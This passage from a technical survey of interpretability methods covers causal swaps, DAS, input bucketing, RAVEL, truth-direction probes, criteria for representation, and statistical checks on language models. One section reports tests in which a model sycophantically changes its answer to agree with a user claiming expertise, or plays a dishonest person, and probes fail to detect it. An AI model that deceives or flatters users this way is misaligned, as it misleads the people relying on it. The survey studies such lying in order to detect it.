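They then built a high-level model that adds up the influence of the three mechanisms, with weights that depend on position. They compared its predicted probabilities with Gemma's on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The combined model averaged 0.95. A purely positional model averaged 0.44, below the 0.50 for giving every group the same probability. It scored poorly largely because it puts all the probability on one group. A version that spreads the probability over neighboring groups, still without the other two mechanisms, scored between 0.69 and 0.84.

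The 0.95 is also based on averages. For each combination of the three positions, the researchers averaged the network's output over 150 swaps and fitted the model to the result. A good match therefore shows that the model predicts how the network's probabilities are spread on average, which is easier than predicting the result of each swap.

### Sorting inputs by which swaps succeed

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the weakness at middle positions by scoring each position separately, which works if the analyst suspects that position matters. Often the analyst has only an overall score and doesn't know how to divide the inputs. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an explanation that passes 70% of the swaps is mostly right or completely misleading, and the score alone isn't enough to tell.

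One approach is to let the swaps themselves define the groups. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues took 1,000 correctly answered examples, tried all million ordered pairs, and looked for the largest set in which every swap succeeded. A single failed swap was enough to keep two examples out of the same set. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, relax this requirement and add a way to check the result on new inputs:

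1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find a candidate alignment with DAS or another method. The procedure is most useful when its IIA is well above chance but clearly below 1.
3. Treat each input as a point, and join two points if swaps in both directions give the predicted output.
4. Search for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are joined. Start from each of the ten best-connected inputs in turn, and keep adding the input that leaves the group most densely joined, until any addition would take it below 98%. Set the largest group aside as a bucket and repeat. The inputs left at the end form a bucket of their own.
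5. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to, using either properties of the input or features of the network's activations.

The 98% threshold keeps occasional failures from splitting a coherent group. Finding the largest fully joined group is also too slow in general, and the step-by-step search may miss it.

Step 3 requires swaps in both directions because a swap can work in one direction and fail in the other. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, the position carrier failed in more than half of the pairs with a digit-labeled base but worked in 92–96% of those with a digit-labeled source. An equal mix of the two kinds of pairs would average about 70%, which is far from the success rate for either kind.

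### What a score of 0.78 concealed

Li and colleagues first tried the method on a logic task whose answer they could compute. GPT-2 small receives six symbols and has to output whether the formula "(A and B) or C" is true. A holds if the third and fifth symbols differ, B if the first and last differ, and C if the second and fourth are the same. After training, the network was right 99.7% of the time.

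The experiment deliberately started with a high-level model that was too coarse because its only variable was the final answer. DAS found a near-perfect match for that variable at the end of the prompt, where the network has to produce the answer, and an earlier site with an IIA of about 0.78. Sorting the inputs produced one bucket in which A and B never both held and another in which they always did. Swaps within a bucket nearly always succeeded, while swaps between buckets often failed.

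This happens because the earlier site carries C. When A and B don't both hold, the final answer is the same as C, so a site that carries only C looks like one that carries the answer. The table shows the possible combinations, assuming that the site carries only C.

| A and B both hold in the base | A and B both hold in the source | Output after the swap | Prediction for the final answer | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
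| no | no | C from the source | C from the source | 1 |
| yes | yes | true | true | 1 |
| no | yes | C from the source | true | 0.5 |
| yes | no | true | C from the source | 0.5 |

Each condition holds half the time, so A and B hold together in a quarter of the inputs. The two inputs in a random pair fall into different buckets 3/8 of the time, and half of those swaps fail. This gives an IIA of 0.81, close to the 0.78 that Li and colleagues measured. A clean representation of something other than the answer would therefore be expected to produce about the measured score, which could be mistaken for evidence of a noisy representation of the answer.

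The table also shows how the sampling could have hidden the mistake. If A and B are both true in a share r of the inputs, IIA is 1 − r(1 − r). At r = 0.05, IIA is about 0.95, even though the site carries no more of the final answer than before.

Li and colleagues then added "A and B" to the high-level model as a variable and repeated the procedure. DAS found a near-perfect site for it and a weaker one in an earlier layer. Sorting the inputs by swaps at the weaker site revealed A as a separate component. They conclude from these two rounds that the network computes "A and B, or C" rather than the equivalent formula "A or C, and B or C". The near-perfect site supports this, because the second formula never computes "A and B". Searching for "A or C" would have tested the second formula more directly, but they report searches only for variables in the first.

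In the logic task, the site appears to carry C for every input, and the score was partial because C and the proposed variable agree on only some inputs. The partial scores in the middle layers of Pîslar and colleagues' addition network could have the same explanation, though they might also mean that the network represents different quantities for different inputs.

### Finding the weak middle without looking for it

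Li and colleagues next applied the method to the positional account of lists. Each prompt had ten groups, such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question about one of them. Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, answered more than 98% of the questions correctly. The researchers took 512 correctly answered prompts and, for every pair, swapped the whole vector at the end of the prompt at layer 15.

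Only 24% of the pairs were joined. The dense bucket contained mainly questions about the first three groups and the last one (0, 1, 2 and 9), and the other bucket contained mainly questions about groups 3 to 8. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had found the same pattern by scoring positions one by one, but this search used no prior information that position mattered.

The 24% is not an IIA, which is the share of swaps that succeed. A pair is joined only if both swaps succeed, so the share of joined pairs can be much lower. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that success depended mainly on the group queried in the source, and little on the group queried in the base. Suppose that swaps from groups 0, 1, 2 and 9 always succeed, and swaps from the others succeed 20% of the time. If the groups come up equally often, IIA is 0.52, but only about 27% of the pairs are joined.

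Two classifiers then predicted the buckets for prompts not used in the sorting. One used only the group number in the question and put 0, 1, 2 and 9 in the dense bucket. Among the prompts it selected, IIA was 90%, and 81% of the pairs were joined. The other used features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. Among the prompts it selected, IIA was 98%, and 97% of the pairs were joined.

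Li and colleagues conclude from the second classifier's better scores that the network's activations encode the boundary between the buckets. This is plausible, since two prompts about the same group can differ in how clearly the network represents the position. But a classifier can also raise both scores by selecting fewer prompts, so the comparison is fair only if the two classifiers select similar numbers. The first classifier also supports a simple rule, "Position works for groups 0, 1, 2 and 9", that anyone can apply by reading the prompt. With the second, one has to run the network to learn whether the explanation covers a given prompt.

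### The risk of selecting inputs that suit the hypothesis

The method must start from a task, a hypothesis and an alignment, so its buckets depend on what the analyst thought to test. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that most of their hypotheses had a single variable. With several interacting variables, small errors could accumulate until no large bucket remains. The number of swaps also grows with the square of the number of inputs, so the 512 prompts required about 260,000 swaps.

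A high score inside a bucket is not evidence by itself, because the search grouped those inputs for scoring well together. Some such groups would exist even if swaps succeeded at random. If 24% of the pairs among 512 inputs were joined by chance, we would expect more than a hundred sets of seven inputs in which every pair is joined. A bucket containing a large share of the inputs can't arise this way, so a bucket's size matters as much as its score. A classifier that works on new inputs is a further safeguard, since groups formed by chance would not follow a rule that applies to new inputs.

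A bucket can also be large but uninformative. In the logic task, the answer is "true" for every input in which A and B both hold. Every swap between two such inputs should leave the answer unchanged, so a site with no effect on the answer would pass too. When the variable was the language of a city, Li and colleagues found buckets in which all cities share a language, and these have the same weakness. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues guarded against this by accepting a set only if it contained at least one impactful pair. The newer procedure has no such rule, although an analyst could easily add one.

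Leaving out the inputs on which a hypothesis fails has the same effect on its score as setting p to 0 in the city example, but stating the rule for leaving them out lets others see what the claim no longer covers. The claim that Gemma retrieves entities by position holds for questions about four of the ten groups, which make up 40% of the prompts if all groups come up equally often. Only 16% of random pairs then have both their base and their source among those prompts, and the classifier's IIA of 90% applies to that 16%.

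## Knowledge of particular facts: attributes, alternatives and error

"The model knows that Paris is in France" is a claim about one city, while IIA is an average over many. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares interpretability methods using facts about 3,552 cities. If an experimenter drew base and source cities from that list at random, only about one pair in 1,776 would include Paris. A network could fail every swap involving Paris and still have an IIA above 0.999. Testing the claim about Paris therefore requires a separate score, calculated from pairs that include Paris.

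### France rather than which other country

The conclusion we can draw from each of those pairs depends on the other city in it. Suppose the base asks for the country of Paris and the source is Madrid. If the swap changes the output from "France" to "Spain", the site carries something that differs between Paris and Madrid and determines which of the two countries the model outputs. This tests France against only one alternative, Spain.

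Many variables besides Country could pass such a test. Suppose every prompt offers a choice, as in "Is Paris in France or Spain?", and the site records only whether a city lies north or south of 43° N. Paris and Lyon are north of that line, and Madrid and Seville are south. If the later layers choose between the northern and southern country accordingly, every swap among the four cities gives the answer that Country predicts.

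The difference appears when the prompts offer France or Italy. Lyon and Milan are both north of the line, so inserting Milan's vector doesn't change the answer for Lyon from "France", while Country predicts "Italy". The network may still answer the question about Milan correctly in an ordinary run by using another site.

Swaps between French and Spanish cities therefore support the claim that the network represents Paris as being in France rather than Spain. Dropping "rather than Spain" from the claim requires source cities from every other country. A few close alternatives can matter more than many distant ones. Belgium, a neighbor with many French speakers, is a harder test than Japan, but if the sources come equally often from 50 other countries, a site that doesn't separate France from Belgium can still score 98%. An open prompt such as "Paris is in the country of" is also a stricter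 test than a choice between two countries, because the network has to produce the right name from its whole vocabulary.

### Separating one attribute from the others

A vector for Paris can encode many facts, and the RAVEL benchmark tests whether a method can isolate one of them. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, with four to six attributes for each. For cities, the attributes are country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude.

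Suppose we use a method that rotates the network's activations and picks out coordinates that may encode a city's continent. Copying their values from the source "Tokyo is a large city" into the base "Paris is in the continent of" should change the answer from "Europe" to "Asia". The source doesn't ask about continents, so if the answer does change, the network encodes Tokyo's continent even when the city is merely mentioned. With the base "People in Paris speak", the same change should leave the answer as "French".

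The cause score is the share of swaps that give the source's value when the base asks about the target attribute A. The isolation score is the share that keep the base's value when the base asks about another attribute B, averaged over the m other attributes:

$$\mathrm{Cause}(A) = P\big(\text{output} = A_{\mathrm{source}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{Iso}(A) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{B \neq A} P\big(\text{output} = B_{\mathrm{base}}\big)$$

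The benchmark's overall score is the average of its cause and isolation scores. Swapping the whole vector tends to score well on cause and badly on isolation. If the network answers the base prompts correctly, a swap that never changes an answer has a perfect isolation score, so its overall score is at least 50%.

Huang and colleagues tested Llama2-7B, a 2023 language model, on cities and other entities absent from the methods' training data, and separately on new prompts. They swapped activations at the end of the entity's name and reported each method's best layer.

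| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the whole vector | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1% | 65.6% |

Ordinary DAS trains the rotation only on the cause score, whereas the multi-task version trains it on both the cause and isolation scores. The multi-task version clearly outperforms the other methods, but 60% is not far above what a swap with no effect would score. Huang and colleagues found that swapping more dimensions generally raised the cause score and lowered the isolation score.

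Even multi-task DAS could not separate country from language, or latitude from longitude, although it could separate language from continent. Huang and colleagues take such failures as information about how the network organizes its knowledge. That seems right, but the isolation score depends on its own high-level model, in which each attribute is a separate variable and changing one leaves the others alone. In the invented network N, the later layers compute the language from the country. If we insert Madrid's country into the question about Lyon's language, the model H predicts "Spanish", but the isolation score counts only "French" as correct. N would therefore get a poor isolation score for country, even though we assumed that the site carries exactly the country.

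### What the language result allows us to say

Li and colleagues used multi-task DAS to look for the language attribute in a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B. The base and source differed only in the city, as in "People in San Francisco speak" and "People in Paris speak". They tried subspaces of 32 to 2,048 dimensions and chose layer 14, again at the end of the city's name. During training, they sampled tests of language five times as often as tests of the other attributes.

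IIA on held-out data was only 14.3%, and about 10% of the pairs gave the predicted answer in both directions. When Li and colleagues grouped the inputs by which swaps succeeded, one group consisted almost entirely of English-speaking cities and another of Spanish-speaking ones. IIA was about 98% within each group and very low among the remaining cities. They conclude that the subspace preserves a few coarse language clusters but does not represent language in general.

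The 98% score is weak evidence even for English and Spanish. The search accepted only groups that scored this high. Swaps between cities that share a language would also succeed if the subspace had no effect. Swaps between an English-speaking and a Spanish-speaking city would test the contrast, but Li and colleagues report that swaps across languages failed. If those swaps had worked reliably, the search could have put both languages in one group.

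A subspace with no effect could produce much of this pattern. Suppose a quarter of the cities are English-speaking, a fifth are Spanish-speaking, and the rest are spread thinly over many languages. About 10% of the pairs would then work simply because both cities are English-speaking or both are Spanish-speaking (0.25² + 0.20² ≈ 0.10). These shares are invented, but they show how the scores could arise even if the subspace doesn't represent English or Spanish.

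There is better evidence that the whole vector contains information about language. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on sparse-autoencoder features from layer 14, and it predicted with 90% accuracy whether a new city was English-speaking, Spanish-speaking or neither. The activations therefore largely distinguish these three groups. The swaps don't show that the network uses the learned subspace to choose a language.

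They also don't show that Llama lacks a representation of language. Multi-task training penalizes a subspace if swapping it changes the answer about the country. If Llama works out the language from the country, as N does, no subspace at that site can change the language without changing the country. The failure would then result from requiring isolation, and the network could still represent country and language together. The training may instead have found a subspace that fit the training pairs but did not carry over to new ones. Running ordinary DAS on the same cities, without the isolation penalty, would help distinguish these explanations.

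### True, likely or widely believed

A network that represents where Paris is might also represent whether a statement about Paris is true. Researchers look for a truth direction, a direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones, usually with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations. A successful probe is weaker evidence than a successful swap, because the network may not use what the probe detects. As with swaps, the chosen inputs determine which variables the experiment can distinguish.

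| Statement | True | Names belong together | Widely believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Australia | no | no | no |
| Paris is not in Australia | yes | no | yes |
| Paris is not in France | no | yes | no |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia | no | yes | by many people |

If the experimenter uses only statements like the first two, the probe could respond to any of these properties. It could also respond to how likely the text is, since "Paris is in France" is true and much more common than "Paris is in Australia". The experimenter can add negated statements to separate truth from the association between the two names. To separate truth from popular belief, the experimenter needs common misconceptions, such as the one about Sydney, or true statements that few people believe.

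Early results were mixed. Marks and Tegmark (2024) found truth directions that carried over to new topics and sentence structures, at layers they had chosen by swapping activations. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) found that earlier classifiers, trained on language models' hidden states, failed on negated versions of the statements. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) disputes their conclusion and proposes that transfer to negation depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. The paper tests transfer by training probes on affirmative statements about six topics and applying them to the negated versions, in Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

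In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that the result also depends on the layer. They trained a separate probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", then tested each probe on negated statements. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe always scores the false statement higher.

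The probes were almost perfect on affirmative statements from layer 4 onward. On negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, but in the middle layers they classified both kinds well. A direction that tracks only whether the city and country belong together would behave like the probes in layers 4 to 10, because it would give a high score to both the true statement "Paris is in France" and the false statement "Paris is not in France".

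Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variation two kinds of direction explained. One kind reverses when the statement is negated, and the other is stable. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% and the stable one about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and in later layers the stable one explained more. An earlier study had examined only layer 12 and described truth as occupying a two-dimensional space. Poulis and colleagues argue that this two-dimensional structure was a stage in the network's processing, not a general property of how it encodes truth.

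Recovery in the middle layers rules out a direction that tracks only whether the names belong together. The direction could still track popular belief, because people who believe that Paris is in France also believe that it is not in Australia. Tasks with several steps are more informative, since few people have written or read a sentence such as "(37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13". Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions for arithmetic, and for counting how many cities on a list are in a given country, emerged much later in the network, and that transfer got worse once a statement required several steps. We would expect this if the factual probes partly track familiar statements. It could also happen if the network does these tasks poorly, because its activations might then not contain the right answer.

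### Moving a truth direction to other kinds of statement

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested how well probes transfer across a wider range of statements in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used five types of truth, which were definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. Probes had an AUROC above 0.95 on the type they were trained on and transferred well to the other four.

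The same probes scored about 0.55, little better than chance, on two kinds of lying. In the first, the network changes its answer to a science or mathematics question to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the second, the prompt asks the network to pretend to be a dishonest person, so Ying and colleagues count true statements as lies and false ones as honest. A probe trained on this second kind scored about 0.28 on the five types of truth, well below chance.

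These failures don't all concern the same variable. In the first test, the label depends on whether the network kept its original answer, which may have been wrong. In the second, the label is the reverse of factual truth. A probe that perfectly tracked factual truth would score 0 on the second test, and one that perfectly tracked whether the statement met the user's expectations would score 1. The measured scores suggest that the probes do neither consistently. A probe for factual truth does not detect lying in these settings, but that doesn't mean it fails to detect truth.

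Ying and colleagues point out that a general truth direction can exist even when probes transfer poorly, because a probe trained on one type of statement can pick up a mixture of general and specific directions. When they trained a single probe on all the types together, including both kinds of lying, it performed about as well as the best separate probes. So some direction separates the chosen labels in every tested setting. Because the training included every tested type, we can't tell from this result how well that direction would work on a new type, such as common misconceptions.

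Wording and layout also affect the directions. Poulis and colleagues found that asking the network to judge correctness changed the direction and could improve transfer to other factual statements. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) reports that directions transferred poorly between some conversation layouts, especially when the lie came early in the prompt. Ending every prompt with the same request to think about truths and lies improved transfer. The request may help the network gather the information in one place, or it may lead the network to judge a statement it would otherwise only process. In the second case, the claim that the network represents whether the statement is true would hold only when the prompt asks for that judgment.

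Ying and colleagues also tested whether the network uses these directions by pushing its activations along them. Pushing along a direction specific to one type of truth raised the network's confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while pushing along the general direction slightly reduced performance. They suggest that the network encodes general truth in a direction it doesn't use to produce true answers.

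### Three criteria for a representation

The gap between encoding something and using it has a long history in the philosophy of mind. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, draws on that work to propose three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
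- **Use:** the network uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations could, at least in principle, represent the property wrongly for some input.

A probe that succeeds on new inputs satisfies the first criterion. To test the second, Harding proposes removing the information about the property, leaving the rest of the vector unchanged, and checking whether performance drops. The removal must prevent later layers from reading the information in any plausible way. RAVEL's isolation score addresses the difficulty of leaving the rest unchanged. The general truth direction found by Ying and colleagues meets the first criterion, but there is little evidence that it meets the second.

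The third criterion matters because people often want to explain a network's mistakes. In Harding's example, BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that BERT took "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation makes sense only if some part of BERT represents parts of speech and can get them wrong. Harding counts a representation as incorrect if it leads later layers to process the input as though it had a property it lacks.

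Information alone isn't enough to define this notion of error. *Use and usability* (2026) gives the example of people who wear prisms over their eyes and at first reach to the left for an object on the right. Their internal states carry as much information about what they see as anyone else's do, so a measure of information gives no reason to call those states wrong.

Swap tests can reveal errors, but common practice hides them. The usual alignment labels Lyon's vector "France" regardless of how the network uses it, so an error appears only as a failed swap. Huang and colleagues and Li and colleagues also focus on inputs that the network answers correctly, which removes most of the cases where a misrepresentation could explain a wrong answer. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, by contrast, swaps usually carried over Gemma's wrong answers to science questions, so the carrier can hold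 a wrong value that the network then uses.

### An error or a different variable

Suppose a modified version of the city network stores Italy's vector for Nice. It answers "Italian" and "Rome" to the two questions about Nice, and answers correctly for the other five cities. It seems natural to say that the network misrepresents the country of Nice. We can also define a variable Country*, which is Italy for Nice and equals Country for every other city. The network represents Country* without error.

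The swaps support Country* over Country. The model with Country makes a wrong prediction whenever Nice is the source, which happens in 24 of the 144 pairs, so its IIA is about 0.83. The model with Country* has an IIA of 1. If the experimenter first discards the inputs that the network answers wrongly, which are the two questions about Nice, both models have an IIA of 1 on the remaining 100 pairs.

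Geiger and colleagues describe a network that almost implements an algorithm. Another algorithm, with the network's mistake built in, fits its behavior perfectly, and by their definition the network strictly implements that one. If we likewise choose a variable that matches the network's behavior even where it makes mistakes, the network never counts as misrepresenting that variable. To say that the network misrepresents something, we therefore have to prefer a variable that fits its behavior less well.

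They offer two reasons for preferring the less accurate model. It may be simpler, and choosing simpler models may lead to better predictions. A larger system may also treat the wrong answer as an error and tend to correct it, so the simpler model would describe what the network is moving toward.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) avoids the problem by dropping the third criterion. It argues that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything on their own, so a test for representation need not include misrepresentation. This makes it easier to decide whether a network has a representation, but Harding's explanation of the "waltzes" error still needs a standard by which the representation is wrong.

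### How far simplicity and correction can decide

Country and Country* give equally long descriptions of the network's answers, even though the definition of Country* needs an exception for Nice. If the list has 3,552 cities and 128 countries, naming one city takes about 12 bits and naming one country takes 7, so the exception adds about 19 bits. Anyone who uses Country to predict the network's answers has to add a note that the network treats Nice as Italian, which also takes about 19 bits. Country is simpler only if the description doesn't have to cover the mistake, and that already assumes it is a mistake.

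When the errors follow a pattern, we can use simplicity to choose between the variables. Suppose a network answers "German" for every Swiss city tested, including Geneva and Lausanne, which are mainly French-speaking. We could list each French-speaking and Italian-speaking city as an error, or say that the network represents the most widely spoken language of the country. The second description is shorter and also predicts "German" for Lugano, an Italian-speaking city that nobody has tested. If the prediction is correct, we have good reason to say that the network represents the country's main language rather than misrepresenting each city's language.

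The early layers of Llama in Poulis and colleagues' experiment are a real case of this kind. They are better described as representing whether the city and the country belong together than as representing truth and misrepresenting it in almost every negated statement. The first description is just as short and fits both affirmative and negated statements. The experiment involved no interventions at those layers, so it supports a claim about the information they carry, not about how the network uses it.

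New inputs are less helpful for Nice. "The network misrepresents Nice as being in Italy" and "the network correctly represents Country*" both predict "Italian", "Rome" and the same result for every swap. If the network answered "Italian" but "Paris", both would be wrong. But the first description explains why the answers about Nice are incorrect, which someone trying to fix the network needs to know. This explanation assumes that the variable should match the real country, a standard that doesn't come from the network's activations.

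Such a standard could come from how training corrects the network. If further training on accurate text moved the vector for Nice toward the one for France, that would be a reason to treat Country as the target. Training no longer corrects a network whose weights are fixed, although its past training may still be relevant. But training to predict text rewards matching what people write, so if most of the training text repeated a misconception, training would push the network toward it. By that standard, the target would be what is widely believed, and a network that did not repeat the misconception would be in error.

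Harding handles this by having the researcher specify the task, which makes representation relative to that task. *Representation in large language models* objects that a general account should avoid such relativity. The relativity does little harm to a claim about a particular fact if the task is explicit. An activation that encodes "Italy" for Nice is a misrepresentation if the task is to name the country a city is in. If the task is to continue text as its writers would, we have to find out what they wrote about Nice before we can call the activation a misrepresentation.

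## Checks on whether a claim survives a change of framing

A claim that a network knows something is more credible if it still holds when the analyst chooses a different variable or different inputs. The analyst can test this, for example, by using the claim to predict how the network will behave on inputs unlike those used to find the variable.

### Predicting correct answers to unfamiliar prompts

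Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, located variables in the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on familiar prompts and used them to predict whether it would answer unfamiliar prompts correctly. They used five tasks from earlier research. The model had to pick out the name that occurs only once in a sentence, make the price comparison from the Alpaca study, name a city's country, answer a multiple-choice exam question, or name the book a passage comes from after being told to hide all knowledge of Harry Potter.

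For each task, Huang and colleagues changed the prompts in two ways that kept the task the same but made the model less accurate. In the city task, they wrote the prompt's labels in Japanese, or they gave two example cities from one country before asking about a city elsewhere. Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, works like this for a variable such as Country:

1. Use DAS on familiar prompts that the model answers correctly, to find the coordinates that carry the variable.
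2. Run the model on an unfamiliar prompt and record both its answer and those coordinates.
3. Insert the coordinates into runs on a sample of the familiar prompts.
4. Count how often the model then gives the recorded answer. A high share predicts that the answer was correct.

Suppose the model answers "France" to a prompt about Lyon with Japanese labels. The method predicts that this answer is right if Lyon's coordinates also produce "France" when inserted into ordinary prompts about Madrid and Osaka. If they rarely do, the model probably reached "France" in some other way, and the method predicts an error.

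Value probing, the other new method, trains a linear classifier to predict the country from the same coordinates. It predicts an error if the classifier has low confidence, for example because the vector lies halfway between the vectors for France and Spain. Huang and colleagues compared both methods with the probability the model assigned to its own answer, and with probes trained on examples of right and wrong answers. The scores below are AUROCs for ranking correct answers above wrong ones.

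| Change to the prompts | Model's own confidence (best version) | Probe at the last word | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names written in Chinese | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| City prompts with Japanese labels | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| City prompts with examples from one country | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Prices in another currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
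| Exam questions with a distracting extra option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes and improved the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Its advantage was smaller on familiar prompts, where the model's own confidence predicted correct exam answers slightly better (0.81 against 0.79). Its score also depended on how Huang and colleagues read the output. With prices in another currency, it scored 0.86 when they extracted the "yes" or "no" from the model's text, but 0.62 when they averaged the word-by-word probabilities over a long stretch of that text.

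These results are good evidence that the variables are useful beyond the prompts on which DAS found them, but weaker evidence that they are the right variables, because Huang and colleagues took their high-level models from earlier studies and did not test rivals. For the exam questions, the variable was only the position of the correct option, which leaves out everything the model knows about law or algebra. In the original six-city example, Country and Language would produce the same training swaps and therefore the same predictions, so successful predictions could not distinguish between them.

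The method also can't detect an error in the variable itself. If a network stores Italy's vector for Nice, it answers "Italy", and inserting that vector elsewhere also produces "Italy". Counterfactual simulation would therefore predict that the answer was correct.

When alignments have similar IIAs, Huang and colleagues suggest preferring the one that better predicts whether the model's answer is correct. Alignments with a higher IIA generally predicted correctness better, but the relationship disappeared as IIA approached 1. Some variables in early layers had a high IIA but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not its final answer is right. An analyst could also use prediction to compare two rival variables, provided that the new prompts include cases on which they differ.

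### The best score out of many

A high score can also result from trying many sites or variables. Suppose an analyst tests 20 sites, each on its own 100 random pairs, and every site has a true IIA of 0.90. Each site has a 6% chance of scoring at least 0.95 by luck, but there is about a 70% chance that at least one of the 20 will. If the analyst reports only the highest-scoring site, readers see that it meets the 0.95 requirement but don't learn that 19 others were tested. Trying three equally good variables at each site would raise the chance to 97%.

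Testing the winner on fresh pairs removes this advantage. Mueller and colleagues keep a private test set for the MIB benchmark, so researchers can tune their methods only on the public data. For sentences about who gave what to whom, the private set uses names and objects that never appear in the public data.

The benchmark also reports both the average score across layers and the score of the best layer. For the carried digit in Llama, DAS averaged 54% and reached 65% in its best layer. The difference isn't necessarily due to luck, since one layer may carry a variable that another does not. But "an IIA of 65%" describes only that one layer, so the analyst has to name the layer. Testing on fresh pairs also doesn't show how much a flexible search could find in any network. To learn that, the analyst can run the same search on an untrained one.

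### Margins of error that allow for repeated looks

The usual margins of error are valid only if the analyst chose the number of tests in advance. But analysts often look at the results after a few hundred swaps and then decide whether to continue. Certified interventional fidelity (CIF), which Asiaee proposes, keeps the margin valid however often they look.

If the analyst fixes the number of swaps n in advance, the true IIA lies within √(log(2/δ)/2n) of the measured score with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 swaps and an error rate δ of 5%, this margin is 0.043. An analyst who may stop at any time needs the wider margin

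$$b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

The error rates δₙ add up to δ over all n, so the chance that the margin is ever too small is at most δ. After 1,000 swaps, the margin is 0.095, more than twice as wide as before, because it has to hold no matter when the swapping stops.

CIF can often lessen this drawback by treating the tests as bets. For each possible value m of the true score, an imaginary gambler starts with one coin and bets on each swap at odds that would be fair if m were correct. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning one coin into 20 is at most 1 in 20. If the gambler reaches 20 coins, the analyst can therefore reject m at an error rate of 5%. The remaining values form the margin of error, which shrinks quickly when nearly all swaps have the same result.

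Asiaee tried both versions on a small network for handwritten digits, after removing half of the 512 units in one layer. The reduced network agreed with the original after about 99% of swaps. To confirm at least 90% agreement, the version with the simple margin took 1,141 tests and the version with bets took 64.

CIF also lets the analyst look for failures without changing the claim. In the eight-city network, the hypothesis that the site carries only the language fails on capital questions when Vienna is the source, and its IIA is about 0.94 when all pairs are equally common. If the analyst suspects Vienna and uses it as the source half the time, the share of successes drops to 0.75. CIF corrects for the extra Viennas by multiplying each result by the source's intended frequency divided by its actual frequency. Vienna gets a weight of 0.25 and every other city gets 1.75, which brings the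 weighted score back to 0.94.

The bound holds for the pair distribution that the analyst declared, not the one used to look for failures. This is correct for a claim about average performance, but a false hypothesis can still receive a high certified score. The analyst should also report the failures with Vienna, since the weighted average hides most of them. Sampling guided by earlier failures can also take more tests than ordinary random sampling. In one borderline case, confirming a score of at least 0.90 took a median of 3,800 tests with guided sampling and 1,217 with random sampling.

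An analyst who chooses among many candidates needs a separate correction for that choice. The simplest correction is to divide the permitted error rate by the number of candidates, so an analyst with 20 sites uses 0.25% for each instead of 5%. The count has to include sites and variables that the analyst tried and dropped. The analyst also has to fix each alignment before testing, because a rotation trained on the test pairs would already fit them.

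No correction makes a certificate for one intervention distribution valid for another. In the reduced digit network, agreement was 0.99 when each unit had a 10% chance of being part of a swap, but 0.69 when the chance was 50%. Asiaee recommends reporting results for several distributions, from weak to strong interventions. An analyst can use CIF to show how precisely they have measured a score, but not whether the variable captures the network's causal structure.

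### New data, new wording and new settings

Fresh pairs test an alignment the analyst has already found. A stricter check repeats the search and compares the results. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) applies this check to circuits. The usual method for finding a circuit scores every connection by its effect on the output, averages the scores over a dataset, and keeps the connections with the largest averages.

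The scores for each connection's effect varied considerably from input to input. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's effect was often close to half its average. With the faster approximations that researchers use in large networks, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. Small changes in the data can therefore change which connections are selected.

Méloux and colleagues compared two circuits by dividing the number of connections that appear in both by the number that appear in either, so identical circuits score 1 and circuits with no shared connections score 0. The average overlap was 0.56 when they resampled the original dataset 100 times with replacement, 0.79 when they generated new datasets, and 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts. These averages don't cover the same tasks, because they paraphrased prompts for only two of the three. Resampling with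 replacement also repeats some examples, so each sample has fewer distinct examples than the original dataset, which may partly explain the lower score for resampling.

Changes to the method had larger effects. For one task in a small Llama model, two settings produced circuits of 10 and 28 connections that shared only three connections (an overlap of 0.086). Yet the two circuits failed to reproduce the model's answer about equally often, 20% and 19% of the time.

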